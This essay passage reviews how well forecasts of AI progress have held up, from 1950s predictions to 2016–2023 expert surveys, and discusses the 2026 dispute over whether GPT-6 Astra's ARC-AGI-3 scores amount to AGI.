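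Mathematicians have not yet accepted the claimed solution. The institute can't award the prize before the second half of 2028, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, but mathematicians may reach a view much sooner. If the result stands, the event in LEAP's forecast will have happened about 14 years before the end of the period in which its experts gave it only a 60% chance of happening.

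### Older predictions

Early forecasters expected progress too soon. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. It took until 1996 for a program to prove a well-known open conjecture in algebra, and people, rather than a program, had proposed the conjecture. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

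Expert panels could be just as wrong as famous enthusiasts. RAND's 1964 automation panel predicted that by 1990 a machine would be able to read an IQ test in English and score above 150. No machine in 1990 could do this, or even hold a sensible conversation about the test. Language models that could attempt the whole test arrived more than thirty years after the predicted date.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This resembles what Alexander found in the surveys, where the expected number of years until AI changed less than it should have. Published predictions aren't a random sample, however, because people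 who expect AI in 20 years write about it more often than people who expect it in 200.

Some optimists predicted progress too late. The AGI researchers whom Baum and the Goertzels polled in 2009 expected human-level AI far sooner than most of their profession did. They thought a machine had an even chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, which was about seven years later than one actually did.

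The 2016 survey also gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, as a 10% forecast should lead people to expect, and the forecast's Brier score is an excellent 0.01. This result is almost no evidence about the accuracy of the survey's 50% date, 2061. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and that forecast will be just as uninformative if the year passes without HLMI.

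### Whether experts now underestimate progress

Recent results from the 2022 survey, the XPT, LEAP's coding forecast and nearly all forecasts about mathematics suggest that experts are too cautious about AI, but this evidence comes mostly from written questions with answers that a computer can mark. Such questions suit language models very well, and companies train their models to do well on them. Forecasters also like these questions because they are easy to score.

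The same researchers were too optimistic about tasks without these advantages, such as those in robotics and games. Their 2016 forecast for a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was about 2022. Several companies have since shown robots that fold clothes, usually more slowly than a person. The combined forecast for beating the best players of *StarCraft II*, a fast strategy game, was also 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019, when it ranked above 99.8% of active players, but the company then moved on to other work.

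Underestimates of progress also become apparent sooner than overestimates. Suppose an expert predicts a score of 50% by the end of 2026. If a model scores 60% in March, the prediction is already known to be too low, but if the best model has reached only 30% by then, nobody can call the prediction wrong until the end of the year. Partway through any forecasting period, the known errors will therefore tend to be cases where progress was faster than expected.

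The four AI results in the XPT are less exposed to this problem, because the organisers chose the questions in advance and also reported the disappointing results in climate technology. They are good evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated language models, but all four reflect the same surprise, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts in the field have resolved so far to show how well calibrated anyone is.

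The best-supported correction is to move forecasts earlier only for written, checkable work in mathematics and programming. Moving the dates for automating surgeons' work or all labour by the same amount would assume that progress in those areas depends on the same things, and the record for robots so far suggests that it does not.

### Whether machines are smarter by every measure

In 2007, the Millennium Project stated that by 2030 machines would be smarter than people by every measure. Machines had not reached that level by October 2026, but the forecast runs until the end of 2030.

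ARC-AGI-3 is a good candidate for a test on which people still do better than AI systems. It consists of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% by September on the version that treats all companies' models alike.

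Machine intelligence can also be measured by how few examples a machine needs to learn. One of the survey's tasks was to beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as they had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that a champion had played about 50,000 games and DeepMind's AlphaGo a hundred million, or 2,000 times as many. By this measure, AlphaGo was a slower learner than the champions it could beat. Neither Levermore nor Alexander thought a machine had done the Go task by 2023, and the median 2022 respondent expected it in 2032.

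Physical work may not count, since the statement covers only intelligence, although planning how to move around a crowded kitchen takes a kind of intelligence.

High scores elsewhere can't make up for a single failure, and they are weaker evidence than they look. When the best people and the best machines both get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which is smarter. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach this point within two years of publication. They also point to evidence that test questions have leaked into training data. A model trained on the answers may do much worse on new questions of the same difficulty.

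The opposite objection is that the statement can never be satisfied, because somebody can always invent another test. That's true if the statement is taken literally, so a fair judge in 2030 would need a list of tests fixed in advance, which the 2007 study didn't provide. Machines already outperform nearly everyone on university exams, programming contests and mathematical problems. People would have easily beaten machines on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but the contest was much closer six months later, so by 2030 there might be no tests left on today's list that people win. A list drawn up in 2030 would probably include some, because the people compiling it would look for tests that machines still lose.

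### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

AGI is an easier standard, and when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some people argued that the model met it. Their best evidence was Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3, which was 99.9% with a different harness, the software around a model that manages what it remembers between steps. OpenAI described the test as saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measured both scores on the same day, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

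Sceptics, including The Next Web in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), object that the second harness used memory features designed by OpenAI, so the higher score partly reflects the work of OpenAI's engineers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also disputed that Astra was AGI.

The objection about the harness is weaker than it first seems, because a customer uses the whole system and has no reason to care which part of it remembers things. 99.9% is a fair description of what the system can do if the same harness works on tasks its designers never considered. If it works mainly on games like these, 62.7% is closer to Astra's general ability.

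Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle the larger question, because the two sides define AGI differently. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks can reasonably treat the benchmark as strong evidence. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which no set of puzzles can establish. That would take trials in law firms, hospitals and accounts departments that compare the system with professionals doing the same work.
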